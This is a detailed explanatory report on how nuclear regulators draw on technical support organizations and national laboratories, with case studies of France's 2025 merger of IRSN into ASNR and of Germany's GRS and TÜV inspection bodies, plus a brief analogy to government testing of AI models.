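# Technical support organizations and national laboratories as extensions of regulator capacity

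## What a technical support organization is and what a regulator cannot hand over

Nuclear regulators decide whether reactors, fuel plants and radiation sources are safe enough to operate. Much of the analysis behind those decisions comes from outside the regulator, from specialized institutes, national laboratories, engineering companies and universities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards, calls a body with a standing role of this kind a technical support organization (TSO). Governments that want to test advanced AI models have begun to borrow expertise in similar ways.

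Because many of these experts work for another body, a regulator's headcount can be a poor guide to the technical work it can draw on. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, had 541 staff at the end of 2024. Its main technical adviser was a separate public institute, IRSN, which had 1,624 permanent staff in nuclear and radiation safety in 2015, according to the IAEA's 2018 reference document *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*. When France merged the two bodies in January 2025, the regulator's staff grew severalfold without any increase in the number of experts in the country.

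Adding the two numbers together would not give a fair count either, because IRSN also advised the health and labor ministries and spent 41 percent of its budget on research, and ASN's 541 already included 57 people on loan from other public bodies, including IRSN. Disputes over such comparisons go back decades. By late 1998, the consultancy TD Martin & Associates had compared regulatory staff per unit of nuclear generation in the United States and other countries. That December, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked its counterparts in France, Japan and Britain for their own figures, according to correspondence in its library (NRC, 2024).

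### Inside or outside the regulator

The IAEA defines a TSO as an organization, or a unit within one, that a regulator or government has designated or otherwise recognized to give the regulator expertise and services in nuclear and radiation safety. Individual consultants do not qualify. A TSO must maintain its expertise over the long term, and safety must be its main field.

An internal TSO is a unit of the regulator, so the regulator can use it without a tender or contract, and its staff already know the regulator's procedures. But an internal TSO has no competitors, so it has to take particular care to keep its knowledge current. An external TSO is a separate legal entity that works primarily for the regulator under a formal arrangement. External TSOs otherwise have little in common. Some are established by law and others by contract, and their funding may be public, private or mixed.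 The figures below, which the IAEA collected for 2015, illustrate the range.

| Country | TSO | Position | Permanent staff | Budget (million euros) | Research share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Technical Support Branch of the regulator | internal | 280 | 24 | 3–5% |
| United States | NRC research office | internal | 205 | 90 | 55% |
| Belgium | Bel V | external | 80 | 12 | 10% |
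| Finland | VTT, a general research center | external | 200 | 20 | 72% |
| France | IRSN | external | 1,624 | 280 | 41% |
| Germany | GRS, a nonprofit company | external | 350 | 60 | 54% |
| South Korea | Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) | external | 530 | 88 | 15% |
| Britain | Unit of the engineering company Amec Foster Wheeler | external | 55 | not given | 10% |

Only the Canadian and American staff in this table are already included in their regulators' headcounts. Staff numbers also leave out a good deal of contracted work. The American office had about 440,000 euros per employee and the Canadian branch about 86,000, probably because the American office pays outside laboratories for much of its research.

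The IAEA's safety standards allow a regulator to set up a standing organization dedicated to supporting it. The regulator must then set clear limits on how far it controls and directs that organization's work. Any other outside help requires a formal contract. In its 2018 document, the IAEA goes further and recommends that a TSO operate independently and choose its own methods and research, so that it can spot problems before the regulator asks about them. That recommendation comes partly from the bodies that would benefit from it, since the Technical and Scientific Support Organization Forum (TSOF), which the IAEA set up in 2010 to bring TSOs together, supported the drafting. It also doesn't suit internal TSOs well, because they by definition answer to the regulator's management.

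### The work

Most TSOs carry out safety reviews. Their engineers read what the operator has submitted and run their own calculations to check whether the plant meets the requirements. The subjects range from reactor physics and coolant flow to fire, earthquakes, software and human error. The engineers use deterministic analysis, in which they assume a particular fault and work out whether the plant would withstand it, and probabilistic analysis, in which they estimate how often faults would combine into an accident.

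Research supplies the experimental data and computer models for these reviews. New experts train by doing it, and it gives existing ones a reason to stay current. The IAEA reports a common view among TSOs that acquiring and maintaining expertise takes as much effort as the direct support that regulators see. A TSO with its own research program costs more to maintain, but it has staff it can reassign when a regulator suddenly needs a large review.

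TSO staff also help with inspections. They may help plan the program or join an inspection that needs special knowledge, such as one to find the root cause of an incident. The inspectors usually belong to the regulator, but South Korean law entrusts several kinds of inspection to KINS, including periodic inspections and inspections of suppliers.

In an emergency, a TSO can estimate how an accident will develop and where radioactive material will travel, and send teams to measure radiation in the field. This forecasting became a much larger part of TSO work after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Some TSOs run their own emergency centers.

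### One application from start to finish

Suppose an operator wants to run an existing reactor at higher power. More power means more heat to remove if a cooling pipe breaks, so the operator has to show that the emergency pumps will still keep the fuel below its temperature limit. It presents the evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe for a stated use. The operator is responsible for that argument and for the plant. The IAEA's guide for regulators, *GSG-12 Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, places prime responsibility for safety on the operator, and a later review by a technical support organization cannot make up for a deficient analysis by the operator.

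The regulator's staff read the application and decide which parts they can judge themselves. They send the pipe-break analysis to the TSO with terms of reference that set the question, the scope and the deadline. The regulator is responsible for choosing what to send and what to ask. If its staff forget to ask about the age of the pumps, the TSO may never look at it.

The TSO's engineers first survey the submission and its risks, choose their methods and repeat the calculation with their own computer model. Someone else then verifies the result. Suppose the engineers find that the fuel stays below the limit, but only narrowly if one pump starts late. Their report gives the operator's position beside their own, states the uncertainties and recommends more frequent pump tests. If the TSO's experts disagree, the record should show it. The TSO is responsible for the quality of its opinion.

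During the review, the TSO's engineers will probably want to question the operator's engineers. The IAEA advises regulators to approve and supervise these contacts, because someone at the plant might otherwise mistake an adviser's remark for an official demand.

The report then goes to the regulator, whose staff check it against the terms of reference and decide whether and how to use it. They could approve the higher power with the pump tests as a condition, approve it without the tests if they have reasons they can defend, ask for a second analysis, or refuse. The regulator is responsible for the decision, even if the TSO's calculation later turns out to be wrong. The operator remains responsible for running the plant safely.

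### What stays with the regulator

The division of responsibility in this example follows Requirement 20 of GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), the IAEA's standard on the governmental and legal framework for safety. Regulators must obtain expert advice where they need it, but "this shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities" (as quoted in the IAEA's TSO document). A regulator therefore cannot excuse a bad decision by pointing to its adviser. The IAEA adds in its staffing guide that regulators should not delegate responsibility for their core functions, which include writing regulations, licensing, review and assessment, inspection and enforcement.

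Read literally, this rule is hard to reconcile with practice. TSOs do a large part of review and assessment, which is a core function, and KINS carries out inspections. The rule makes sense only if a regulator can delegate tasks while remaining accountable for them. That distinction becomes much less clear in a meeting where the adviser is the only person who understands the calculation.

A regulator therefore needs core competence, which is the in-house expertise to specify outside work, judge the result and take the decision. The IAEA calls a regulator with this ability an "intelligent customer". Its staff should be able to recognize a problem, decide whether it calls for outside help, supervise the work, and understand and evaluate the advice. They also need some experience in managing technical projects. A regulator that commissions research should also have people who can define the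 question, pick a suitable institution and assess the quality of the results.

The IAEA also recommends that outside experts be at least as qualified as the regulator's staff in similar work. The staff who judge the advice will therefore often know less about the subject than the experts who gave it. They can still check whether the report answers the question, whether someone verified the calculation and whether the conclusions follow from the results. But they may well miss a subtle error in the physics, and a second opinion from another provider is better protection against that.

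The IAEA sets no minimum number of staff for core competence and no ratio of inside to outside staff, because the right size depends on the facilities, the national laws and the style of regulation. As a rough test, it says that a regulator, whatever its arrangements, should have enough staff with basic knowledge and skills to run the regulatory system without outside experts immediately available. The regulator should also be able to fill its emergency role at all times, if necessary by taking people off routine work. New regulators may rely heavily on others at first, but the IAEA expects them to become more self-sufficient as they mature.

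Heavy use of outside experts does not by itself show that a regulator is weak. A regulator may hire them because it lacks a skill or because an unexpected application has overloaded its staff, but it may also want a second opinion on work its own staff could do.

### Conflicts of interest

An adviser has a conflict of interest when another tie, such as a contract with the operator or a stake in a supplier, could bias its advice. GSR Part 1 requires arrangements to prevent such conflicts. But if the only organizations with the necessary knowledge have interests that may conflict with the regulator's, the regulator may still consult them, as long as it monitors their work and checks their advice for bias.

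The problem is common because an engineer who can check a pipe-break analysis for the regulator can also write one for an operator. When a TSO serves both, the IAEA recommends using separate analyses, people, equipment, and software or methods for each. A TSO that reviews a new plant for the regulator would thus take no part in preparing the applicant's case. In practice, TSOs often can't keep the equipment and the software or methods separate, since there may be only one reliable computer model or test rig for a given question. In that case, the IAEA recommends that separate teams use it independently. This protects against engineers approving their own work, but a flaw in the shared model would affect both results.

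Other conflicts are harder to remove. The IAEA lists joint research with interested parties as a possible source of conflict, but it also looks for research programs and access to operating experience as evidence of an adviser's competence. Some countries are also too small to sustain two separate groups of nuclear experts. Internal TSOs have an advantage if they work only for the regulator. Some, however, provide services such as radiation-dose measurement to the companies the regulator licenses, and these TSOs need the same precautions.

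The regulator itself can put pressure on its advisers. The IAEA warns the staff who supervise outside work against inappropriately influencing its outcome. Even an adviser with no ties to industry is of little use if it learns which answer the regulator wants.

### National laboratories and research centers

A national laboratory is a large publicly funded research laboratory. In the United States the Department of Energy usually owns it and a contractor runs it. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two of the best known, began as part of the project to build the atomic bomb.

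A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a US research body that a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs, as are some centers for policy analysis and systems engineering. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for the US Congress, counted 41 of them in February 2026. The Energy Department sponsored 16 and the NRC one. A national laboratory or FFRDC is a TSO only if a regulator or government recognizes it as one.

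Agencies use federally funded research and development centers partly because contractors are free of many federal restrictions on pay and hiring, which makes it easier to recruit scientists. The centers also have facilities and equipment that an agency could not easily duplicate, and special access to government and supplier data. Long agreements provide continuity, since a contract runs for up to five years and the agency can renew it after a review. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

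These privileges come with limits. An FFRDC must be free of organizational conflicts of interest and may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It may work for other agencies only where the private sector lacks the capability. Gallo notes that before founding an FFRDC, an agency must also make sure it has the expertise to review the center's performance. This requirement closely resembles the IAEA's call for an intelligent customer, but it is part of American procurement rules that cover cancer research and astronomy as well as reactors.

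AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Many of the people who can test frontier models, the most capable models of their time, work for AI companies, universities or independent research groups. Governments also need specialists, secure facilities and sometimes secret information to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A small testing office is unlikely to have all of these.

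## France: an outside expert institute merged into the regulator

Until the end of 2024, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) licensed and inspected France's reactors, fuel plants and users of radiation sources, with the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) as its main adviser. A law of 21 May 2024 merged them into the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) on 1 January 2025. About 1,600 IRSN staff moved to the new regulator, and most kept the same job in the same place.

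### How ASN used IRSN

ASN was an independent authority led by five commissioners. It made most licensing decisions, but the government made the largest ones, such as whether to permit construction of a reactor, after getting ASN's opinion. IRSN, which parliament created in 2001, answered to the ministers for the environment, health, research, industry and defense, and employed its staff under private labor law.

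At the end of 2021, IRSN had 1,725 employees and a yearly budget of 272 million euros. It spent 39.1 percent of that on research and 52.6 percent on technical support and public service, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Jean-Christophe Niel, IRSN's last director general, told a committee of deputies that support for ASN took up 25 to 30 percent of the institute's resources (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2024). IRSN also served the ministries and the separate regulator for military nuclear sites.

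ASN and IRSN set out the principles of their cooperation in a five-year agreement and listed the tasks in a yearly protocol. ASN could therefore steer the program of work, but it did not hold the budget for it. ASN reported that in 2024 the tasks took 422 staff-years, a little under a quarter of IRSN's workforce of 1,789, and that the budget was 88.4 million euros. The state's research budget supplied 45.1 million and a levy on nuclear operators 41.3 million, and IRSN drew on its reserves to keep up with inflation. The government consulted ASN about the state's part, but ASN had no obvious way to move the budget to another provider if it was unhappy with IRSN's work.

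EDF, which runs France's power reactors, paid 47.5 million of the 60.5 million euros that the levy raised in 2024. It was paying for reviews of its own safety cases, but because parliament had written the levy into law, EDF could neither choose its reviewer nor withhold payment after a critical report.

The share of IRSN's budget devoted to ASN had been shrinking for years. In 2012 it was 84 million of 212 million euros, according to ASN's *Technical support*, an undated guide on the regulator's website. By 2024 IRSN's total budget had grown by 45 percent, but the part for ASN had grown by only 5 percent, well below inflation over those twelve years.

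In the same guide, ASN put IRSN's output at an average of 700 expert opinions a year. ASNR (2025) counted 399 documents that IRSN delivered to ASN in 2024, apparently including 179 opinions. The two figures probably cover different kinds of document, so they are poor evidence that output fell.

For cases with especially high stakes, ASN also consulted one of seven standing committees of outside experts. Their members came from universities, research bodies and associations, and some worked for nuclear operators. IRSN usually presented its report to the committee, which sent its advice to ASN's director general before ASN took its position. From 2009, ASN published its questions to the committees, their opinions and its resulting position, while IRSN published summaries of its reports, so outsiders could check whether ASN had followed its advisers.

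Parliament also followed some of these cases. From 2021, EDF found stress corrosion cracks in reactor pipes. Such cracks form in metal under tension in a corrosive environment. The problem first came up in parliament at ASN's annual hearings before OPECST, a joint office of both chambers that assesses scientific and technological choices. OPECST then examined it in separate hearings, as its chairman, Stéphane Piednoir, recalled in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 196* (2024).

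ASN had wanted for years to diversify its sources of expertise. In 2012 it hired British and Belgian experts to assess the storage of waste from the Melox fuel plant, for comparison with IRSN's assessment. It also paid the inspection company Bureau Veritas for work on X-ray generators and an environmental association, Robin des Bois, for a study of phosphogypsum dumps and coal ash. These purchases stayed very small. In 2024, ASN committed about 350,000 euros to outside expertise, 0.4 percent of what IRSN's support cost. In practice, IRSN was ASN's only adviser on most nuclear questions.

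### The reform of 2023 and 2024

In early 2023 the government announced that it would break up IRSN and combine its technical skills with ASN's. The energy minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, asked ASN, IRSN and the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) to send proposals by the end of February. The CEA is a public research body that also operates nuclear facilities, so ASN regulated it.

The government wanted to build new reactors and expected more applications. It argued that a single body would be more independent and could review applications in fewer steps. It also expected the merger to bring closer links in nuclear research, and it promised to keep the pay and working conditions of IRSN's staff.

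Deputies rejected the plan in March 2023 and complained that the government had not prepared it properly, according to press reports listed in the encyclopedia article *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection*. OPECST then studied the question and supported a reform in July 2023, and the government included several of OPECST's suggestions in a new bill. The Assemblée nationale's committee removed the article that created the merged authority, but the full chamber approved the merger in March 2024, and the bill became law in May.

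The CEA took over IRSN's dosimeter service, which produced 1.5 million badges a year for people who might be exposed to radiation at work, and the armed forces ministry took over its expertise on military nuclear installations. The remaining 1,600 or so IRSN employees joined about 500 civil servants from ASN in the new authority, ASNR. About three quarters of ASNR's staff therefore have private-law contracts, which is unusual for a French state authority and has complicated its administration. The state's accounting system, for instance, could not pay them, so ASNR had to keep IRSN's system running as well.

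The staff councils of both bodies objected to the proposed organization. In October 2024, *Amendement n° II-CF1676* (de Courson, 2024), a budget amendment in the lower house, proposed delaying the merger by a year. It cited Niel, who had told deputies that more time would allow calmer work. It also cited ASN's chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, who had called the budget outlook worrying and put the cost of creating ASNR at 6 million euros. Nobody moved the amendment when its turn came.

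The new authority's funding also fell short. Doroszczuk told OPECST in November that it needed 158.1 million euros for operations and investment in 2025, 19.4 million more than the government's draft budget provided. Parliament eventually approved 135.3 million, about 3 million less than the draft.

### The dispute over expertise and decision

The main objection was that the people who assess a risk should not work under those who decide what to do about it. The trade union confederation CGT made this case in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, which described the separation as an internationally recognized principle, especially for health and environmental risks. An expert who works for the decision-maker may soften a finding that would make the decision awkward. This could happen without an order, simply because the expert knows what the organization has already told the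 operator.

The managements of IRSN and ASN both accepted that assessing a risk and preparing a decision were different tasks. If a plant has a safety problem, an expert judges how serious it is. An official then prepares the decision by weighing the expert's opinion, the operator's proposals and other interests, and the authority decides whether the plant may keep running. Karine Herviou, IRSN's deputy director for nuclear safety, told members of parliament that the managements disagreed because ASN wanted the same employees to be able to do the expert's job one day and the official's the next. IRSN's staff strongly opposed this, and many of those who worked between the two functions were resigning.

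ASN's position had practical advantages. Specialists are scarce, and an engineer who has helped to prepare decisions probably writes more useful advice. Olivier Dubois, one of ASN's commissioners, told OPECST that information would also flow more easily within a single body. If inspectors found damaged concrete at a power plant, ASNR's experts and researchers could start work on the problem together. IRSN could already do this when ASN passed the information on, so the gain depends on how much information was lost between the two bodies. Neither side offered figures.

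Parliament did not simply accept ASN's view and required ASNR by law to distinguish between expert assessment and decision in its internal rules, publish the results of its assessments and set up an ethics committee. ASNR's commissioners adopted the rules in January 2025, after presenting them to OPECST. These safeguards make it harder for managers to suppress an inconvenient opinion, but they are less effective when the expert tones down the opinion before publication.

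Whether the merger makes the advice of IRSN's experts more independent depends on whether ministers or the regulator were more likely to put pressure on them. As a separate institute, IRSN was independent of ASN but answered to ministers, who wanted more reactors. ASNR's commissioners serve non-renewable six-year terms and may not take instructions from the government. The merger therefore moved the experts further from ministers and closer to the regulator.

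Some deputies still feared political pressure. Maxime Laisney, a left-wing deputy, had obtained the unpublished report behind the president's decision to merge the two bodies. In his reading, the president wanted control over civil nuclear decisions and was willing to accommodate operators who wanted less demanding safety rules. Hubert Ott, a centrist, took the absence of any major nuclear accident in France as objective proof that the dual system worked. This is weak evidence, because major accidents are rare under any system and their absence does not show which part of the French system prevented them.

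According to Niel, every official audit, including one by the Court of Auditors in 2021, had found that IRSN did its job well. Niel ran the institute and had an interest in defending it, but had also been director general of ASN for ten years. The government's published reasons for the merger concerned the coming workload and did not include any failure by IRSN. Other countries offered no clear lesson. Belgium had considered a merger and decided against it, according to Niel, while Japan had carried one out in 2014.

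The other main worry was disruption. Resignations from IRSN rose by 40 percent between 2023 and 2024. Niel warned deputies against reading too much into this figure and considered other signs more informative. Managers made up 17 percent of those who resigned, a larger share than in earlier years. Between 2019 and 2023, before the law passed, the number of employees with one year's service had doubled, while the number with 15 to 19 years had fallen. The institute was therefore already losing experienced staff before the merger, and it is hard to say how much the reform added to the loss.

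To prepare for the merger, IRSN, which had 1,300 purchase and sales contracts, sent 2,500 letters telling its partners that the contract holder would change. Niel reported that officials at the US Department of Energy, which oversees the American national laboratories, might have questions about working with a body that now belonged partly to the state. Less than two months before the merger, Niel also doubted that ASNR could function properly on its first day.

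### What the first two years have shown

ASNR continued to operate after the merger, despite some fears of a collapse. In 2025 its commissioners met 48 times, issued 19 opinions and took 29 decisions, according to ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026). The authority also continued to coordinate Pianoforte, a large European research partnership on radiation protection inherited from IRSN. The clearest practical gain is probably in emergencies, because a single crisis center now brings together the staff who oversee the operator's response and the teams who measure radiation in the field. ASN reported that it and IRSN had created the center in the summer of 2024 and tested it in several exercises that autumn.

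To avoid interruptions, ASN's commissioners chose to combine only the two bodies' management and support functions on the first day of the merger and to leave their technical departments side by side. Olivier Gupta, ASNR's director general, wrote in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* (2026) that managers agreed on principles for reorganizing the technical departments in June 2025 and planned to present the new structure to staff representatives in spring 2026. The first year therefore provides little evidence on whether integrated teams are faster, or whether they blur the line between expertise and decision.

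EDF's application to build two reactors of a new design, the EPR2, at Penly in Normandy shows how ASNR handled an application in 2025. ASNR's safety assessment department, which came from IRSN, assesses such applications for the departments that prepare decisions. The standing committee for reactors then gives its own advice to ASNR's director general. It met on the design of the safety systems in June, on accidents without core melt in November, and on hazards to the plant in December. After taking ASNR's opinion, the government decides whether EDF may build. The steps follow the same order as before the merger, but the assessors and the people who use their work now work under the same director general.

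ASNR publishes its expert opinions, as the law requires, and says it wants the public to see how they relate to its decisions. Before 2025, however, IRSN and ASN were separate institutions with their own directors and press offices, so a disagreement between them was a disagreement between two organizations. Now a reader has to find it by comparing ASNR's expert opinion with its decision.

The authority has more than 2,000 employees but still needs outside help. In 2025 it paid 186,000 euros for other expertise, including a study of what inspectors overseeing the EPR2 could learn from the construction of the Flamanville reactor. In October 2026 it invited independent firms to bid to review EDF's environmental impact study for two more EPR2 reactors, at Gravelines, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026).

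Conflicts of interest also remain. ASNR's ethics officer dealt with 91 cases in 2025, 21 of them about employees' next career steps. Gupta argued that movement between the authority and the companies it regulates is essential in a field with so few specialists, because it spreads technical knowledge and a culture of safety. That may well be true, but an engineer who hopes for a job at EDF has a reason to be lenient with EDF, whether they work for a separate institute or the merged regulator.

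Funding has become the most serious problem. Before the merger, several budget programs funded nuclear oversight, and a finance report by the Assemblée nationale criticized this arrangement as hard to follow. ASNR now has a single program, with 359 million euros in the initial 2025 budget, and it expected about 25 million more from sources such as research partners and paid services. The operators' levy no longer goes directly to the experts, and an equivalent sum goes to the state's general budget. The new arrangement is easier to follow, but it probably leaves the experts' work more vulnerable to cuts when the government looks for savings.

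In *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026), ASNR's commissioners objected to a government plan for 2026 to 2028 that would cut the operating budget by about 30 million euros from its 2025 level of 135 million. They wrote that support costs left little room for quick savings, so much of the cut would fall on technical work, especially research. They also asked the government to cancel the planned loss of ten posts in 2027 and 2028 and to restore six research posts lost in the merger. ASNR has an interest in asking for more money, but its concern matches earlier warnings from critics of the reform that research might suffer.

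ASNR has continued to do research since the merger. In November 2026 it opened facilities at Cadarache in southern France to test passive safety systems, which are designed to work without pumps or outside power. It wants to use the results to assess small and unconventional reactors independently of their designers (World Nuclear News, *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility*, 2026). Few regulators have their own test equipment, and these facilities are the strongest example so far of what a merged authority can offer. Running them will require continued funding.

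Most of the evidence on the first year comes from ASNR itself. Its commissioners declared it fully operational in a March 2026 editorial (ASNR, 2026). The law required a second report on the reform to OPECST by July 2026, and foreign regulators are due to examine the authority in an IAEA-organized peer review in 2027. That review should be a better test than ASNR's own account, especially if the technical departments have spent a year or more in their new structure by then.

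### From 541 staff to more than 2,000

The figures in the table come from the annual reports of ASN and ASNR. The budgets are not fully comparable, because other ministries paid some of ASN's running costs and, in 2025, some of ASNR's.

| | ASN, 2024 | IRSN, 2024 | ASNR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the end of the year | 541 | 1,789 | 2,126 |
| Of these, on loan from other bodies | 57 | not given | 24 |
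| Qualified inspectors | 332 | – | 367 |
| Budget (million euros) | 75 | 307 | 359, plus about 25 of its own income |

On 2 January 2025, ASNR (2025) announced that it employed more than 2,000 people, roughly four times ASN's staff two days earlier, although France had gained no experts. ASNR had fewer staff than ASN and IRSN combined, mainly because the dosimeter and defense teams had gone elsewhere. Both former bodies may also have counted some IRSN employees on loan to ASN.

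The number of inspectors rose much less, from 332 to 367 over the following year. Most of the newcomers from IRSN had not been supporting the regulator before the merger. IRSN's support for ASN took 422 staff-years in 2024, and its other employees did research, monitored the environment, advised ministries or kept the institute running. ASNR had 2,126 people at the end of 2025, but its budget is set in staff-years and allowed for 2,025.

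## Germany: a nonprofit company and the inspection associations

In Germany, the states (Länder) license and supervise the nuclear plants on their territory, and the federal environment ministry oversees the states. Germany therefore has no single nuclear regulator that could absorb its technical advisers, as France's did. The ministry gets most of its technical advice from a nonprofit company, the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS). The states get theirs mainly from the technical inspection associations, the Technische Überwachungsvereine (TÜV), which also own nearly half of GRS.

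### Who licenses and who oversees

In each state, a ministry acts as the nuclear authority. It grants licenses, inspects plants and supervises their dismantling. The federal environment ministry drafts laws and safety requirements, and it can order a state to apply the law differently. By 2019 it had not issued such an order for ten years, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Germany* (2019), a peer review by 17 regulatory experts from 16 countries.

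Nuclear waste is a federal responsibility. The Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management (BASE) licenses storage facilities for high-level waste, supervises repositories and oversees the search for a final disposal site. A federal company, the Bundesgesellschaft für Endlagerung (BGE), operates the repositories. Parliament separated the operator from the supervisor in 2016.

### Inspectors for the states

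The TÜV organizations grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers, and they now test cars, elevators and industrial equipment for paying customers. Three of them, TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland, also work for the state nuclear authorities.

The states usually have long-term framework agreements that oblige the TÜV organizations to perform certain tasks and keep qualified staff for them. When an operator submits a safety case, TÜV engineers typically check the drawings and inspection plans, run their own calculations and write an expert report. The state authority reviews the report and decides. It pays the experts from its own budget and charges the operator fees for licensing and supervision.

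The IAEA found that TÜV engineers were almost permanently present at the plants and often spent more time there than the authorities' own staff. The reviewers did not think this weakened the authorities, and they found that the states generally had enough engineers of their own. But neither the states nor the federal authorities had internal guidance on how to review and assess a submission, so how closely a state checks a TÜV report probably depends a good deal on which official receives it.

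### A company with two kinds of owner

GRS has been Germany's central expert organization for nuclear safety since 1977. The federal government and the TÜV organizations each hold 46.15 percent of its shares, and Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia hold 3.85 percent each, according to the environment ministry (BMUKN) page *Global Research for Safety*. The public owners have a majority, 53.85 percent, only if the federal government and both states vote together, because the federal government and one state hold exactly half.

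The supervisory board had twelve members at the end of 2025. Five came from TÜV organizations, four from the environment ministry, one from the finance ministry and two from the states. A politician from the environment ministry chaired it, with a TÜV Süd manager as deputy. The company then had 354 employees, 292 of them in scientific and technical jobs, according to GRS's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026).

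Its revenue in 2025 was 47.1 million euros. The breakdown below comes from a company brochure, GRS's *Profil 2026* (2026).

| Source of revenue | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Environment ministry, BASE and the radiation protection office | 42% |
| Environment ministry's research funding | 32% |
| Research ministry | 6% |
| BGE, the waste disposal company | 6% |
| Other public clients and TÜV organizations | 7% |
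| Foreign clients, including the EU | 7% |

Much of this money pays for GRS's own research. Such research brought in 25.0 million euros in 2025, or 53 percent of GRS's revenue. GRS must keep this share above half to remain a nonprofit research institution under German tax law. About 9.7 million of the 25.0 million euros came from the environment ministry and its two offices, outside the ministry's research funding. The other roughly 10 million euros from these authorities, a little over a fifth of GRS's revenue, paid for work they commissioned directly.

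Research and advice are less separate in practice than in the accounts, since GRS develops methods in its research projects and then uses them in its reviews. GRS also manages the environment ministry's funding program for reactor safety research, and the ministry's research funding pays for 13.2 million euros of GRS's own projects. If that money comes from the same program, as seems likely, GRS has to keep its program managers well separated from its researchers.

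### From a computer code to a recommendation

One of GRS's main products is ATHLET, a computer code that calculates how water and steam move through a reactor and carry away its heat. Together with COCOSYS, a code for the containment building, it can simulate an accident from the first fault to the release of radioactive material.

GRS recently used ATHLET in an EU project on small reactors that supply heat and hydrogen as well as electricity. GRS modeled the reactor, project partners modeled the energy network in another program, and the team linked the two models so that a change in one would affect the other. They then simulated sudden changes in demand. When demand for heat fell, the control system lowered the reactor's power until it settled at a new level. When demand jumped while the reactor was already at full load, the physics of the core pushed its power up to 103.7 percent. GRS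 concluded that some designs might need an extra control to keep such a jump from triggering an automatic shutdown, an issue a regulator could raise with an applicant.

More than 250 organizations and authorities around the world use GRS's codes. A flaw in one of the codes could therefore affect many reviews at once, but GRS also has many users who might find it.

GRS also analyzes events at nuclear plants to work out what happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. If it could, GRS writes a notice recommending safety improvements for other plants. Germany has no power reactors left in operation, so GRS now studies events at foreign power reactors, German research reactors, and German plants being dismantled.

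### Independence from owners and clients

The ownership of GRS is awkward when the environment ministry wants to check a state's decision. The state has probably relied on a TÜV report, and the TÜV organizations partly own GRS, the ministry's main adviser. GRS also pays its staff under the TÜV collective agreement. Its engineers could well hesitate to criticize a shareholder's work.

But the TÜV organizations are a minority on the board, and GRS does not aim to make a profit. The ministry can also consult other advisers, such as the Öko-Institut, a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, or standing commissions of independent experts. The ministry probably influences GRS more than the TÜV owners do, because the ministry and its offices provide about three quarters of GRS's revenue.

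Waste disposal creates a more direct conflict, because GRS works both for BASE, the supervisor, and for BGE, the company that BASE supervises. For example, BGE is converting Konrad, a former mine, into a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste, and it asked GRS to check whether the safety case still matched current science. A 1986 analysis had assumed that a layer of limestone would hold back radioactive iodine, but newer data did not support this. Without that assumption, the calculated concentration of iodine-129 in groundwater near the surface was 8.25 times as high. GRS told BGE to drop the assumption and presented its results to other specialists in October 2024. GRS was evidently willing to give a paying client bad news, but BASE should still use a different organization if it later needs an independent review of the same analysis.

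GRS has set itself rules for work abroad. It reviews the solutions that operators or manufacturers submit to a regulator, and works for those companies only in exceptional cases and with the regulator's permission. It turns down foreign reviews that would conflict with its work for the federal government. It also stays out of countries that have not yet made a final decision on nuclear power. This last rule protects Germany's political credibility more than the quality of GRS's advice.

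In 2019 the IAEA reviewers described GRS as independent of economic interests, which seems generous given that commercial inspection bodies partly own it. They also concluded that the environment ministry used outside experts effectively, made the final decisions itself and was competent enough to act as an "intelligent customer".

The same review gives some reason to doubt that last point. The ministry and BASE employed few engineers, and most of their staff had trained in law or natural sciences. Engineers could earn more in industry and tended to find the federal work too abstract. Staff who had moved from support organizations partly filled the gap, but they may be inclined to trust their former colleagues. The reviewers suggested that the federal authorities make sure they had enough engineers.

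According to Nuclear Engineering International, a follow-up mission, which BASE had scheduled for October 2023, found that Germany had carried out all six recommendations and 23 of the 25 suggestions from 2019. That is a good record, but the IAEA warns against using the number of findings to measure a country's safety system or compare it with another's.

### After the last reactors closed

Germany shut down its last three power reactors on 15 April 2023. The 2019 review had reported that the support organizations working for the states expected substantial staff cuts, but that GRS did not, because the government wanted to retain expertise on reactors in neighboring countries.

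GRS has shrunk all the same. The 2019 figures below come from GRS's *Geschäftsbericht 2023* (2024) and the rest from the 2025 report.

| GRS | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | not given | 399 | 373 | 354 |
| Billable hours (thousands) | 438 | 421 | 411 | 378 |
| Revenue (million euros) | 53.3 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 47.1 |
| Foreign share of revenue | 9.0% | 8.6% | 3.8% | 6.6% |

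The decline began before the last closures and has been gradual. From 2025 the environment ministry cut the funds available to GRS by about 6 million euros a year. GRS had prepared by reducing its staff in stages, and it has been giving up office space. It made a small profit in 2025, mainly because it released money set aside for possible repayments, and it had 61 million euros in the bank. GRS is in no immediate danger, but it lists loss of know-how first among its risks.

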